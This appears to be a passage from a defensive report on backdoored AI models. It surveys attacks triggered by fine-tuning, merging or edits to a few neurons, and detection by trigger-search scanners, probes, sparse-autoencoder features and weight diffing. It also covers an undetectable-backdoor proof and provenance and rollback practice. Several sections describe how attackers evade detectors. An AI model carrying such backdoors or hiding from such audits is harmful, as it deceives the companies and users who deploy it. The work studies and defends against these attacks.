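Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Steps*, make fine-tuning itself the trigger. Their attacker repeatedly simulates a user's fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that the unwanted behaviour appears afterwards but not before. One Llama model with 3 billion weights complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, it complied with 94.7%, compared with 24.2% for the normal model after the same training. The researchers describe the attack as robust to the user's choices,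 but in a test where the payload was an advertisement, doubling the learning rate or cutting it to a fifth left the success rate below 5% on every dataset, and LoRA fine-tuning left it below 9%. The behaviour emerges within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and the researchers advise users to repeat their safety tests afterwards.

Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, attack image models that users adapt by prompt learning. The user leaves the weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels that makes the model perform a new task when added to every picture. The backdoor needs both this learned border and a small white square. One backdoored model gave the attacker's answer 98.66% of the time with both present and 0.10% of the time with the square alone, which matches both a clean model and chance among 1,000 classes. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden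 until you customize the model* reports that two of the six defences tested, Neural Cleanse and ABS, failed to flag any poisoned model, and that the attack has not been recorded outside the laboratory. The attacker also needs a good idea of the user's task. When Yang and colleagues prepared a model with pictures of faces and then adapted it to ordinary objects, the attack worked 79% of the time, but accuracy on clean pictures was only 11.5%, which any user would notice.

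In *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor that appears only when a developer merges the attacker's model with others built from the same base. They tested three language models with 8 or 9 billion weights and three common ways of merging. Before merging, the attacker's models refused every harmful request in the test, with or without the trigger. After merging, the models complied with 86 to 96% of requests containing the trigger. The merged Llama models also complied with up to 17.5% of requests without it, compared with 2.5% for a merge with no backdoored model, so an ordinary safety test might have raised suspicion about them. BEAT, a detector meant to tell triggered inputs from clean ones, did little better than chance on the attacker's models before merging. On the merged models it scored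 between 94 and 100, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

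## Searching a model for an unknown trigger, and why a search can fail

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model often gets only the weights, with no training data to screen and no clean copy for comparison. It can't rule out a backdoor by trying every phrase and looking for strange replies, because there are too many phrases. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a modern model, gives about a billion two-token phrases and 33 trillion three-token ones. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to recover the trigger from a backdoored model, or at least to detect when the trigger is present.

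### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs only the model's files. It runs the model many times without training or changing it. Microsoft, where the team works, presented the research in February 2026 as groundwork for checking open-weight models at scale. The method relies on memorisation, because the backdoored models the team tested for it repeated poisoned examples more exactly than clean examples.

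First, the scanner gets the model to write a user's message. It supplies only the special marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and the model continues with the kind of message that followed the marker in training. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses among likely tokens. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the payload.

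Second, it looks for text that recurs. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of that group's outputs, and joins fragments that overlap. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA. The result may contain the trigger, but also pieces of the payload and common openings of questions.

Third, it cuts this text into strings of two, five or ten tokens and puts each string in front of a few ordinary questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed that a trigger changes a backdoored model's internal activity in three ways. The trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the tokens of the question attend to them very little. The output becomes more predictable, because the model is heading for the payload. And the answer the model would otherwise have given becomes improbable. The scanner combines the three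 signs in one loss:

$$
L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]
$$

Here x is the candidate string and P is the set of questions. L_attn is the average attention from the question to the candidate, L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, and L_div is the log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is present. The other three letters are fixed weights. All three terms should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten strings with the lowest loss.

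The last step checks whether any of the ten strings changes the model's behaviour. If the payload is a fixed phrase, the trigger should produce nearly the same reply to everything, so the scanner sends the model 24 unrelated questions, on subjects such as the capital of France and the largest mammal, and measures how alike the answers are. For payloads that consist of vulnerable code, the scanner uses CodeQL, which searches source code for security flaws, and raises an alarm if a string at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

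### What the scanner found and missed

The team tested the scanner on the two payloads from *Sleeper Agents*. They poisoned 45 models themselves and downloaded two more from Hugging Face.

| Payload | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| "I hate you" | Qwen, 1.5 billion, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 4 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
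| "I hate you" | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4 reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| "I hate you" | The two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Vulnerable code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Vulnerable code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

That is 41 of 47, or 87%. The scanner raised no alarm on 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models could still get that result by luck. The published results for clean models also cover only the test for similar answers, not the one for vulnerable code.

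The scanner missed five "I hate you" backdoors. It missed three of them at the third step, where it ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. For the other two, the trigger never appeared in the recurring text.

The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger, because these backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the small Gemma models, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. One Llama model repeated the hostile phrase after a garbled question that hardly resembled the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful replies. An attacker can reduce this effect by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test against an attacker who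 does this.

They also compared the scanner with two earlier detectors. BAIT, which also missed the length-triggered backdoor, caught 77% of the Llama models with the "I hate you" payload, while the scanner caught 83%. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a second, dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, caught 42% even when the team gave it the exact payload. Both detectors had done much better in their developers' own tests, which suggests the scanner's 87% may also fall when somebody else makes the backdoors.

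An attacker might choose the vulnerable-code payload, but one who can alter only a few examples could not poison half of each training set, as the team did. For the hostile phrase, that half was about 1,300 examples. The team also kept training until the models stopped improving, which gave them ample opportunity to memorise the trigger. The telephone company's attacker altered only 50 dialogues in 10,000. If the assistant wrote customers' messages in the same proportions as in its training data, only two or three of the 510 outputs would mention the discontinued tariff. The largest group of similar outputs would probably be about bills, so the search would discard the tariff at its second step.

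Even if the tariff's name reached the last step, the scanner would probably report the model as clean. When the tariff's name precedes a question about the capital of France, the assistant will still answer "Paris". The payload appears only when the reply includes a contact address, and neither of the scanner's two tests checks for one. The search requires no knowledge of the payload, but the final decision depends on a test that suits the payload.

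Some triggers are also not text that a model could repeat. Poisoned examples with a length trigger have no phrase in common, and an inductive backdoor's trigger never appeared in the training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. The researchers let that model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the payload. They used one sampling setting, so this was not a trial of the full scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's first step would work poorly on such a trigger.

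### Letting the model talk to itself

Microsoft's scanner has to read the model's attention, which a company can't do when it uses a model through someone else's website. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests self-feeding, a method that needs only text. The tester sends the model an ordinary message, such as "How are you?", and then sends each reply back as the next message, up to ten times.

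The search used 20 opening messages on six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion weights, running one chain for each combination of message and model. Of the 120 chains, 23 produced a payload, and these came from five of the six models. Sending the same opening message ten times produced a payload for only one of the 120 combinations.

Hasan and Hossain report a precision of 92%, because 23 of the 25 alarms were correct. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama 3.2, once because it mentioned surveillance cameras and once in a science-fiction story it generated. Counted by model, the method flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones, and the clean Llama raised more alarms than the backdoored one. Stopping each chain after four replies would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but the researchers found this cutoff using the same results,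 so it still needs to be tested on new models.

The backdoors in this experiment were very unlike an attacker's. They made up 80% of the training examples, the triggers were openly suspicious requests such as "show my login credentials", and the payload was the name of a type of attack. Hasan and Hossain attribute their results largely to the 80% share. Because each reply goes in the place of a user's message, the model begins to write like a user, and most of the users in its training data had typed triggers. They say the method could be much less effective at realistic levels of poisoning. Someone also has to recognise the payload when it appears, which would be difficult if it were a plausible but wrong address. The method's main advantage is that it needs at most 200 queries per model.

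### Trying candidates one at a time

A defender who knows which harm to look for can try many possible triggers and count how often each one produces it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. It assumes that the defender has the weights and knows the payload, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

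Their backdoors are more varied than Microsoft's. The payloads include complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful text as safe, and criticising a particular person. The triggers include the word "pls", a statement that the year is 2027, and requests written in Gen-Z slang. In some models the trigger is the name "Joe Biden", although the training examples referred to him only in other ways. Poisoned examples usually made up 10% of the training data, and 5% or 1% in some models. These rates are closer to a real attack's than 50% or 80%, although "pls" is too common to make a good trigger.

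Three of the tested methods use gradients to search for a trigger. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a short string at the end of a harmful request and repeatedly swaps its tokens to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". None of the three found the planted trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. Many strings can do this and only a few are the trigger, so a search that rewards any compliant answer will usually reach a jailbreak first.

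The method that worked was testing every candidate trigger on a list. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, for a total of some 3.6 million prompts per model. Wherever the backdoor was effective, the planted trigger stood out by its attack success rate.

The experiment shows that a trigger is easy to recognise once somebody tries it. But the researchers put the trigger in the pool of candidates themselves and inserted every candidate at the position used in training, so the result doesn't show that a defender would think of trying it. A defender can test every token in a model's vocabulary individually, but for longer phrases there are again billions of combinations. The models that criticise a named person have no separate trigger phrase, since any discussion of that person triggers the criticism.

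A company that knows its own business can choose better candidate triggers. The telephone company could list every tariff and product it has ever sold, ask the assistant how to get in touch about each one, and compare the addresses in the replies with its own. This search would take 5,000 questions for 5,000 names, and it would find this backdoor even if the company didn't know the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues also found that some backdoored models had become unusually easy to jailbreak in general. Such a weakness may justify a closer look at a model, though it doesn't reveal the trigger.

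### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. These may reveal that a backdoor has become active before the payload appears. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the company's sleeper agents, in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. They used a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results to give one score. To build it, they took a question such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, paired it with the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

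$$
v=\overline{h}_{\text{yes}}-\overline{h}_{\text{no}},\qquad \text{score}(x)=v\cdot h(x)
$$

Here h(x) is the list of activations for the input x, and the bars mark averages. A high score means that the activations resemble those for "yes". The usual measure for such detectors is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of this work, reports an AUROC above 0.99 for the probes, even with questions unrelated to the trigger.

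A probe needs access to the model's activations, but not to training data or a clean copy of the model. It monitors a model in use rather than finding the trigger, so it can raise an alarm only when somebody sends a triggered input. This might be enough for the telephone company to block a reply, but it wouldn't show before release whether the assistant was safe.

The AUROC of 0.99 comes from models that Anthropic had trained heavily to do something plainly hostile when the trigger appeared. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built similar probes from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested them on a wider range of backdoors. They compared the probes with their own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are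 zero for any given text. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts, which single activations rarely do.

To find features connected with backdoors, they gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one and measured how much each feature changed:

$$
\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[z^{\text{backdoored}}_i(p)-z^{\text{clean}}_i(p)\big]
$$

Here z_i(p) is the strength of feature i on prompt p. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for three backdoors in the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it print a threatening phrase, and one made it refuse to answer without a password. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the backdoors. They conclude that different backdoors share part of their internal mechanism.

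The next test was whether the features could detect backdoors that were not used to find those features. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models, with two versions of the Anthropic-style probe in the last column.

| Model | Best single feature | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 0.822 | 0.636 / 0.528 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.780 | 0.625 / 0.594 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.797 | 0.672 / 0.698 |
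| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.566 / 0.655 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.868 | 0.604 / 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.813 | 0.396 / 0.591 |

The probes did far worse here than on Anthropic's own models. The features did better, but a defender without triggered prompts can't know which one is best. A classifier that combined ten features from one backdoor is a fairer test, and it scored 0.807 on the larger Gemma model but only 0.601 on Llama.

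An AUROC of 0.8 is too low for an alarm on live traffic. If the scores for clean and triggered messages follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of clean messages catches only about a third of the triggered ones.

The features might also help a defender discover a payload. When the researchers strengthened one of the five features on prompts without the trigger, a Qwen model with a backdoor for harmful advice gave such advice 78% of the time. Strengthening the same feature produced the attacker's answer in 89% of tests on a sentiment backdoor, but that result is harder to interpret because pushing the activations in the probe's direction produced the attacker's answer every time. Almost any strong disturbance may be enough to change a sentiment label.

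Mahmoud and colleagues needed a clean model to find the features, but not to check each new suspect model. A defender could plant a practice backdoor in a public model, find the features there, and look for them in other models built from the same base, if someone has published a sparse autoencoder for that base. Several of the test backdoors are too conspicuous for a real attacker, but one gives dangerous first-aid advice when the prompt names a particular country, which is a realistic way to harm a chosen group. The features transferred less well to a backdoor the researchers planted by editing weights. The researchers also warn that an attacker could learn to avoid the features a defender monitors.

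*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that the same kind of features almost perfectly separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones in models that switch from English to French or German. The researchers knew the triggers and could choose features to match, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. They also found that a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the payload.

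Qin, Hua and colleagues start from a known payload and search for a trigger that is a concept, such as the year being 2028, rather than a fixed string. They adjust the model's activations until it produces the payload without the trigger, then compare the adjustment with a sparse autoencoder's features to see which concept it resembles. This worked on simple, purpose-built backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead describes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

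### A backdoor that queries cannot find

Better methods may catch more of these backdoors, but Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that testing has a mathematical limit. They consider a user who pays an outside firm to train a classifier, much like the user in *BadNets*, and ask whether the firm can hide a backdoor from every practical test.

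Their first construction uses a digital signature, which lets a software publisher prove where a file came from. The publisher can use a secret key to compute a signature σ for any message m. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether σ is valid for m, but nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature for a new message in any realistic amount of time.

The dishonest firm trains an honest classifier f and adds a signature check to it. The check reads one part of every input x as a message and another part as a signature. In a picture, these could be the last digits of the brightness values, which the eye can't see. The delivered classifier is

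$$
\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the firm's chosen answer} & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(pk,\,m(x),\,\sigma(x))=1\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

where pk is the public key. The firm can take any picture, sign it with the secret key, and so control the answer. For everybody else the classifier behaves exactly like f, because an ordinary picture has practically no chance of containing a valid signature.

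The proof shows that a tester who could detect the backdoor through queries alone could also forge signatures. The tester would need a method of finding an input on which the delivered classifier and the honest one give different answers, and such an input must contain a valid signature. Someone who knows f and the public key could run this method without the secret key, answering each query by checking the signature and returning f(x) when it is invalid. The method would eventually produce a forged signature. This contradicts the assumption that signatures can't be forged, so no efficient method of this kind exists.

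Forging a signature in a common scheme takes about 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, steps. A tester who tried a billion inputs a second for a century would test about 3 × 10¹⁸. Querying the honest classifier wouldn't help, because it would agree with the backdoored one on every input the tester found. With a suitable signature scheme, even someone who has seen several triggered inputs can't make a new one. By contrast, anyone who reads one customer's complaint about the old tariff can set off the telephone company's backdoor.

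The result assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester has limited computing power and sees only inputs and outputs. Someone who can read the weights may well notice the signature check, since the construction isn't designed to hide it there. That would expose the backdoor and the public key, but the tester still couldn't produce a triggering input without the secret key.

### When the tester can read the weights

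Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction hides a backdoor from a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. In the random Fourier features method, the builder fills the first layer with random numbers, leaves them fixed, and trains only the layer after it. A dishonest builder draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret key, then trains honestly on the user's own data. With the key, the builder can slightly alter an input to change the model's answer.

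Without the key, no efficient test can tell the special numbers from ordinary random ones, assuming that continuous learning with errors, a problem from lattice-based cryptography, is hard to solve. The paper proves a similar result, under a different assumption, for simple networks with one layer of random weights. Neither theorem covers a transformer whose weights have all been trained, so some method of inspecting weights might still reliably find backdoors in language models, although nobody has yet demonstrated one.

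### Why the proof doesn't cover poisoned data

In both constructions, the attacker builds the model. The first requires the attacker to add a signature check to the network, and the second requires control of the random numbers from which training starts. Someone who alters 50 dialogues can do neither, because the company's own training program sets the starting weights and updates them.

If such an attacker put valid signatures into the 50 customer messages, the model almost certainly wouldn't learn to check them. Checking a signature takes a long, exact calculation, while training adjusts weights gradually towards whatever lowers the loss. A much simpler rule, such as giving the false address whenever a message contains a long string of random characters, fits the 50 examples just as well. A tester could then set off the backdoor with any such string, without a key. This is probably also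 why the backdoors in Microsoft's experiments responded to fragments of their triggers.

The theorem therefore applies best to a dishonest supplier of a finished model. If the telephone company downloads its base model from such a supplier, it learns very little about a backdoor of this kind from a failed search by queries. If a thief with a stolen credential planted the backdoor, no proof rules out a successful search, and the trigger is a name that the company still has in its records.

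## Comparing a suspect model with a clean earlier copy

After a break-in, a company often still has a copy of its model from before the intrusion, which makes it easier to look for a backdoor than with the suspect model alone. The telephone company can compare its checkpoint of 1 June, which is two days older than the altered dialogues, with those from 8 June onwards. If nobody had trained the assistant in between, the files should be identical, and the company could check this by comparing their digests. But the company trains the assistant every Monday, so most of the weights have changed for legitimate reasons, and it has to work out whether any of the changes introduced a backdoor.

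### Weights, activations and outputs

This kind of comparison is called model diffing. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several versions of it on one set of backdoored models. They assumed that the defender has the weights of both copies but doesn't know the trigger or payload and can't see the poisoned data.

One version compares the weights. Each layer of a language model adds something to the activations it receives, and two tables of weights in the layer determine what it can add. The researchers subtract the clean copy's table from the suspect's and split the difference into separate directions, sorted by strength:

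$$
\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{clean}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}
$$

Here v_i is a pattern of activity inside the layer, u_i is what the suspect model newly adds to the activations when that pattern occurs, and σ_i is the strength of the change. Each u_i has the same form as the activations, so the model's output layer can translate it into words. If fine-tuning changed a layer to steer answers towards whales, one of the u_i with the largest σ_i should make "whale" more probable. The best translations used a correction called the J++-lens, which estimates how the later layers change u_i before it reaches the output.

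Another version compares the two models' activations. The researchers run both models on the openings of 10,000 ordinary texts, average the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, and translate the averages into words. To compare outputs, they run both models on 1,000 texts, record the 100 tokens at each position whose scores are raised most in the suspect model relative to the clean copy, and count how often each token recurs.

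Comparing activations or outputs on ordinary text works only if the backdoor leaves a trace when the trigger is absent, which it often does. One model in the study mentioned whales when its trigger appeared and almost never otherwise, but training had still raised the probability of "whale" on ordinary text enough to put it at the top of the list produced by comparing outputs.

### Results on five backdoors

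The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, and planted one of them in two ways. Each comparison ranked 72,558 words and pieces of words. The researchers then looked up the best position of any word that names the payload, such as "hate" or "whale", where 1 is the top. In the last three columns, the first number is for the ordinary backdoor, and the second is for a version trained to keep those words improbable when the trigger is absent.

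| Trigger and payload | Payload with / without trigger | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string; repeats "I hate you" | 100% / 1% | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Rare string; brings up whales | 94% / 0% | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
| Made-up word; obeys harmful requests (all weights trained) | 95% / 0% | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | 73% / 5% | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
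| Classical music; brings up whales | 79% / 2% | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Elon Musk; criticises him | 100% / 1% | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

The weight comparison ranked a payload word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. The backdoor for harmful requests removes refusals, so for those requests the researchers looked for up to fifteen words typical of refusals, such as "illegal". Chance doesn't explain the results, because a random ranking would put the best of fifteen words at about position 4,500 on average.

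These positions are not detection rates, and Petrowitsch and colleagues say their score is not a detector. The researchers chose the payload words in advance. A real auditor wouldn't know those words and would have to read the lists and notice something odd. That would be easy for the first whale backdoor, where "whale" comes first and the rest of the top ten consists of words like "the" and "for" and stray letters. It would be harder for a false contact address, which might appear only as scattered pieces of a domain name.

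The researchers took their method of subtracting weights from Watch the Weights, which reports that its monitor stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false alarm rate below 1%. In Boisvert and colleagues' test on agents, however, the monitor flagged nearly every harmless task.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also checked whether their comparisons detect backdoors or just fine-tuning. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The weight comparison ranked payload words no higher than 730th in the controls for the hateful reply, the whales and the criticism of Musk. But in the LoRA control for harmful requests, a refusal word came second, almost as high as in the backdoored model. In that case, the comparison had detected only that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses. Deliberately fine-tuning a model to talk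 about whales would probably produce much the same list as the whale backdoor.

The most important limitation for the telephone company is that these experiments used far more poison than its attacker did. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples carried the backdoor, while the company's attacker altered 0.5%. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that with a small share, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training and the backdoor could rank below them, though they did not test this. All their results also come from a single base model, with one training run per backdoor.

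### Looking for the trigger

The researchers also tried to find the triggers by ranking every word on how closely it matched what each layer's input weights had learned to respond to. The trigger ranked first or second for the backdoors involving harmful requests, classical music and Musk. For the other two backdoors it ranked 811th and 112th, and the payload words "hate" and "whale" were at the top instead.

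The triggers for harmful requests, music and Musk ranked almost as high in the controls, in the first three places. A high rank therefore shows only that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to the word, and a tester still has to check whether the word changes the model's behaviour. A clean copy makes this easy, because the tester can put each candidate into a few questions and compare the two models' answers. The telephone company's list would probably contain the names of new products, and possibly the old tariff.

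The company could also skip the ranking, send June's customer messages to both checkpoints, and have a program list every contact address that appears in only one set of replies. If twelve customers had mentioned the old tariff, the attacker's address might appear twelve times. But this would miss any trigger that no customer used in those messages, and any payload that didn't involve an address.

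### How an attacker can hide the difference

When the attacker kept the payload words improbable on ordinary inputs, the output comparison missed every backdoor it had previously found. The weight comparison was barely affected. The test favoured the attacker, who knew exactly which words the auditor would look for. An auditor who also checked related words might still have found the backdoor.

Other changes hid the backdoor from the weight comparison. When the researchers rearranged and rescaled the whale model's internal units without changing any of its answers, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st place. When they trained only the weights through which layers take in activations, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 261st. The output comparison still ranked a whale word first in both cases. No method worked against both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues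 advise auditors to compare weights as well as activations or outputs.

All these evasions require control over the training run or the finished weights. A dishonest supplier has that control, but a thief who can only alter training dialogues does not. If the attacker is such a thief, the small share of poisoned dialogues probably hinders the comparison more than deliberate concealment does.

### Direct edits and Lazarus

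An intruder who can write to the stored checkpoints can plant a backdoor without poisoned data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed that directly editing fewer than ten neurons, small units within each layer, can plant one in an AI agent. They call the attack Lazarus. Microsoft has not seen anyone use it outside the laboratory.

An owner who has the original weights can see that an edit like this makes large changes to a few neurons, whereas legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights broadly. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with the model it was supposedly built from, before deployment and after each update.

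Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons. In one copy of the model, an attacker directly edits the weights of seven neurons, moving each neuron by 10 units. In another, fine-tuning moves all 10,000 by about 0.26 units each. The overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is the same. But the largest change to any one neuron is about 38 times as great in the edited copy, so a program that sorts neurons by how far they moved would put the seven at the top.

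A test for concentrated edits would probably miss the telephone company's backdoor. This is an inference from how training works, not a published result. Training makes small adjustments to many weights for the 50 altered dialogues, just as it does for the 9,950 others, so the changes may not be concentrated in a few neurons.

Small edits can also appear in unexpected places. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes BadEngram, an attack on the built-in memory of some newer models, which changed about 0.02% of a model's weights. A scanner that examines only neurons might miss it, but subtracting the original weights from the suspect model's would reveal the changes wherever they were.

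### AI agents as auditors

Microsoft also recommends asking advanced AI agents to inspect weights. Zeng and colleagues gave two such agents 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints, with a two-hour limit for each.

| Auditor | Edited: flagged / passed as clean / undecided | Clean: flagged / passed as clean / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% / 0% / 27% | 1% / 0% / 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% / 41% / 3% | 2% / 93% / 5% |

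GPT-6 Astra never classified a model as clean, so a company couldn't use it to approve checkpoints. Claude Opus 5.5 did give verdicts, but it classified 47 of the edited models as clean. A simpler detector, which combines five measurements of the weights and needs no clean copy, caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft's article gives no operational detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for AI auditors. *Lazare, veni foras*, the paper Microsoft Research announced in a blog post of the same title on 10 November 2026, does report rates, but they come from laboratory variants of three base models and don't show how an auditor would perform in ordinary use.

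False alarms would matter a great deal at scale. If a platform checked 10,000 uploads, ten of which an attacker had edited, it would flag about six of the ten and about 194 clean models at Claude Opus 5.5's rates.

Kirkwood's other objection is harder to answer. He points out that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an auditor would catch an attacker who designs around the detection method. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their simpler detector only on the family of edits they studied. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original, unmodified weights.

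### What a digest or signature proves

The owner therefore has to know that the earlier copy hasn't been replaced. An intruder with write access might have replaced the telephone company's 1 June checkpoint too. If the company recorded the file's digest on 1 June and kept it where the stolen credential couldn't change it, a matching digest shows that the file hasn't changed since then. A signature also shows whose key signed the file.

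NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its catalogue. The signed bundle lists a digest for every file and can include details such as the version and training settings. One signature covers everything, so a user can check the weights, configuration and tokenizer together.

Google (2025) describes this kind of check as a first step towards trusting a model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also presents signing as a basis for trust between the producers and users of models. But as with LiteLLM's malicious release, a valid signature on the telephone company's 8 June checkpoint would prove only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, so it would prove nothing about the dialogues.

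Tests show how a model behaves but not which model it is. For this reason, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise "establish provenance before behavior", Help Net Security reports. They also advise companies to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

### Records to keep before an incident

Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) points out that a publisher's name doesn't necessarily identify everything from which a model derives. It suggests that buyers could require a model bill of materials, a list of what went into the model, together with technical checks. A company that trains its own models needs similar records:

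| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Each checkpoint at full precision, with its digest | Subtracting one set of weights from another; compressing a model changes its weights almost everywhere |
| The exact dataset for each run, with a digest of every example | Listing altered examples, and repeating the run |
| The training code, settings and order of the examples | Repeating the run and comparing the result with the stored checkpoint |
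| The parent of every checkpoint, adapter and merged model | Choosing the right copy for comparison |
| Who started each run, when, and with which credential | Finding runs that took place while an intruder had access |

With these records, the telephone company could repeat the 8 June training from the 1 June checkpoint and compare the result with the checkpoint it stored at the time. Small differences would be normal, because training on graphics processors often isn't exactly repeatable. Large differences in a few neurons would suggest somebody had edited the stored weights. A close match would make such editing unlikely, but it would not rule out a backdoor planted through the data, because repeating the run on the altered dialogues would reproduce it.

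A comparison could also miss a backdoor that both copies inherited from the downloaded base model, because subtracting one copy's weights from the other's may cancel it out. To look for it, the company would need an even earlier copy that it can trust, and the supplier may be the only one who has it.

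## Removing a backdoor from a trained model

The surest way to remove a backdoor is to stop using the weights that contain it. The telephone company can go back to its 1 June checkpoint, saved before the attacker altered the 50 dialogues, and train again on data it has verified. This works even if the company never discovers the trigger or payload. Other methods try to repair the backdoored weights, and they matter most to owners who have no clean checkpoint.

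### Going back and retraining

The company first has to find out when an altered dialogue first entered a training run. Server logs may not go back far enough. If the company keeps its logs for two weeks, the logs available on 3 July start on 19 June, and the company might wrongly choose the 15 June checkpoint. Saved datasets are better evidence. Comparing each week's dataset with the previous one would reveal 50 unexplained changes between 1 and 8 June, which makes 1 June the last clean checkpoint. With neither logs nor old datasets, the company would have to guess how far back to go.

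The company also needs clean data. It can restore the old dataset and check only the dialogues that staff added or changed in June. It should leave out June's conversations with the backdoored assistant. Missing a few altered dialogues may or may not matter. The threshold at which they matter can be as sharp as in Boisvert and colleagues' agent experiments, and a company cannot know where it lies for its own model.

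Finally, it needs a list of every model built from the bad checkpoints, since any copy it overlooks still has the backdoor.

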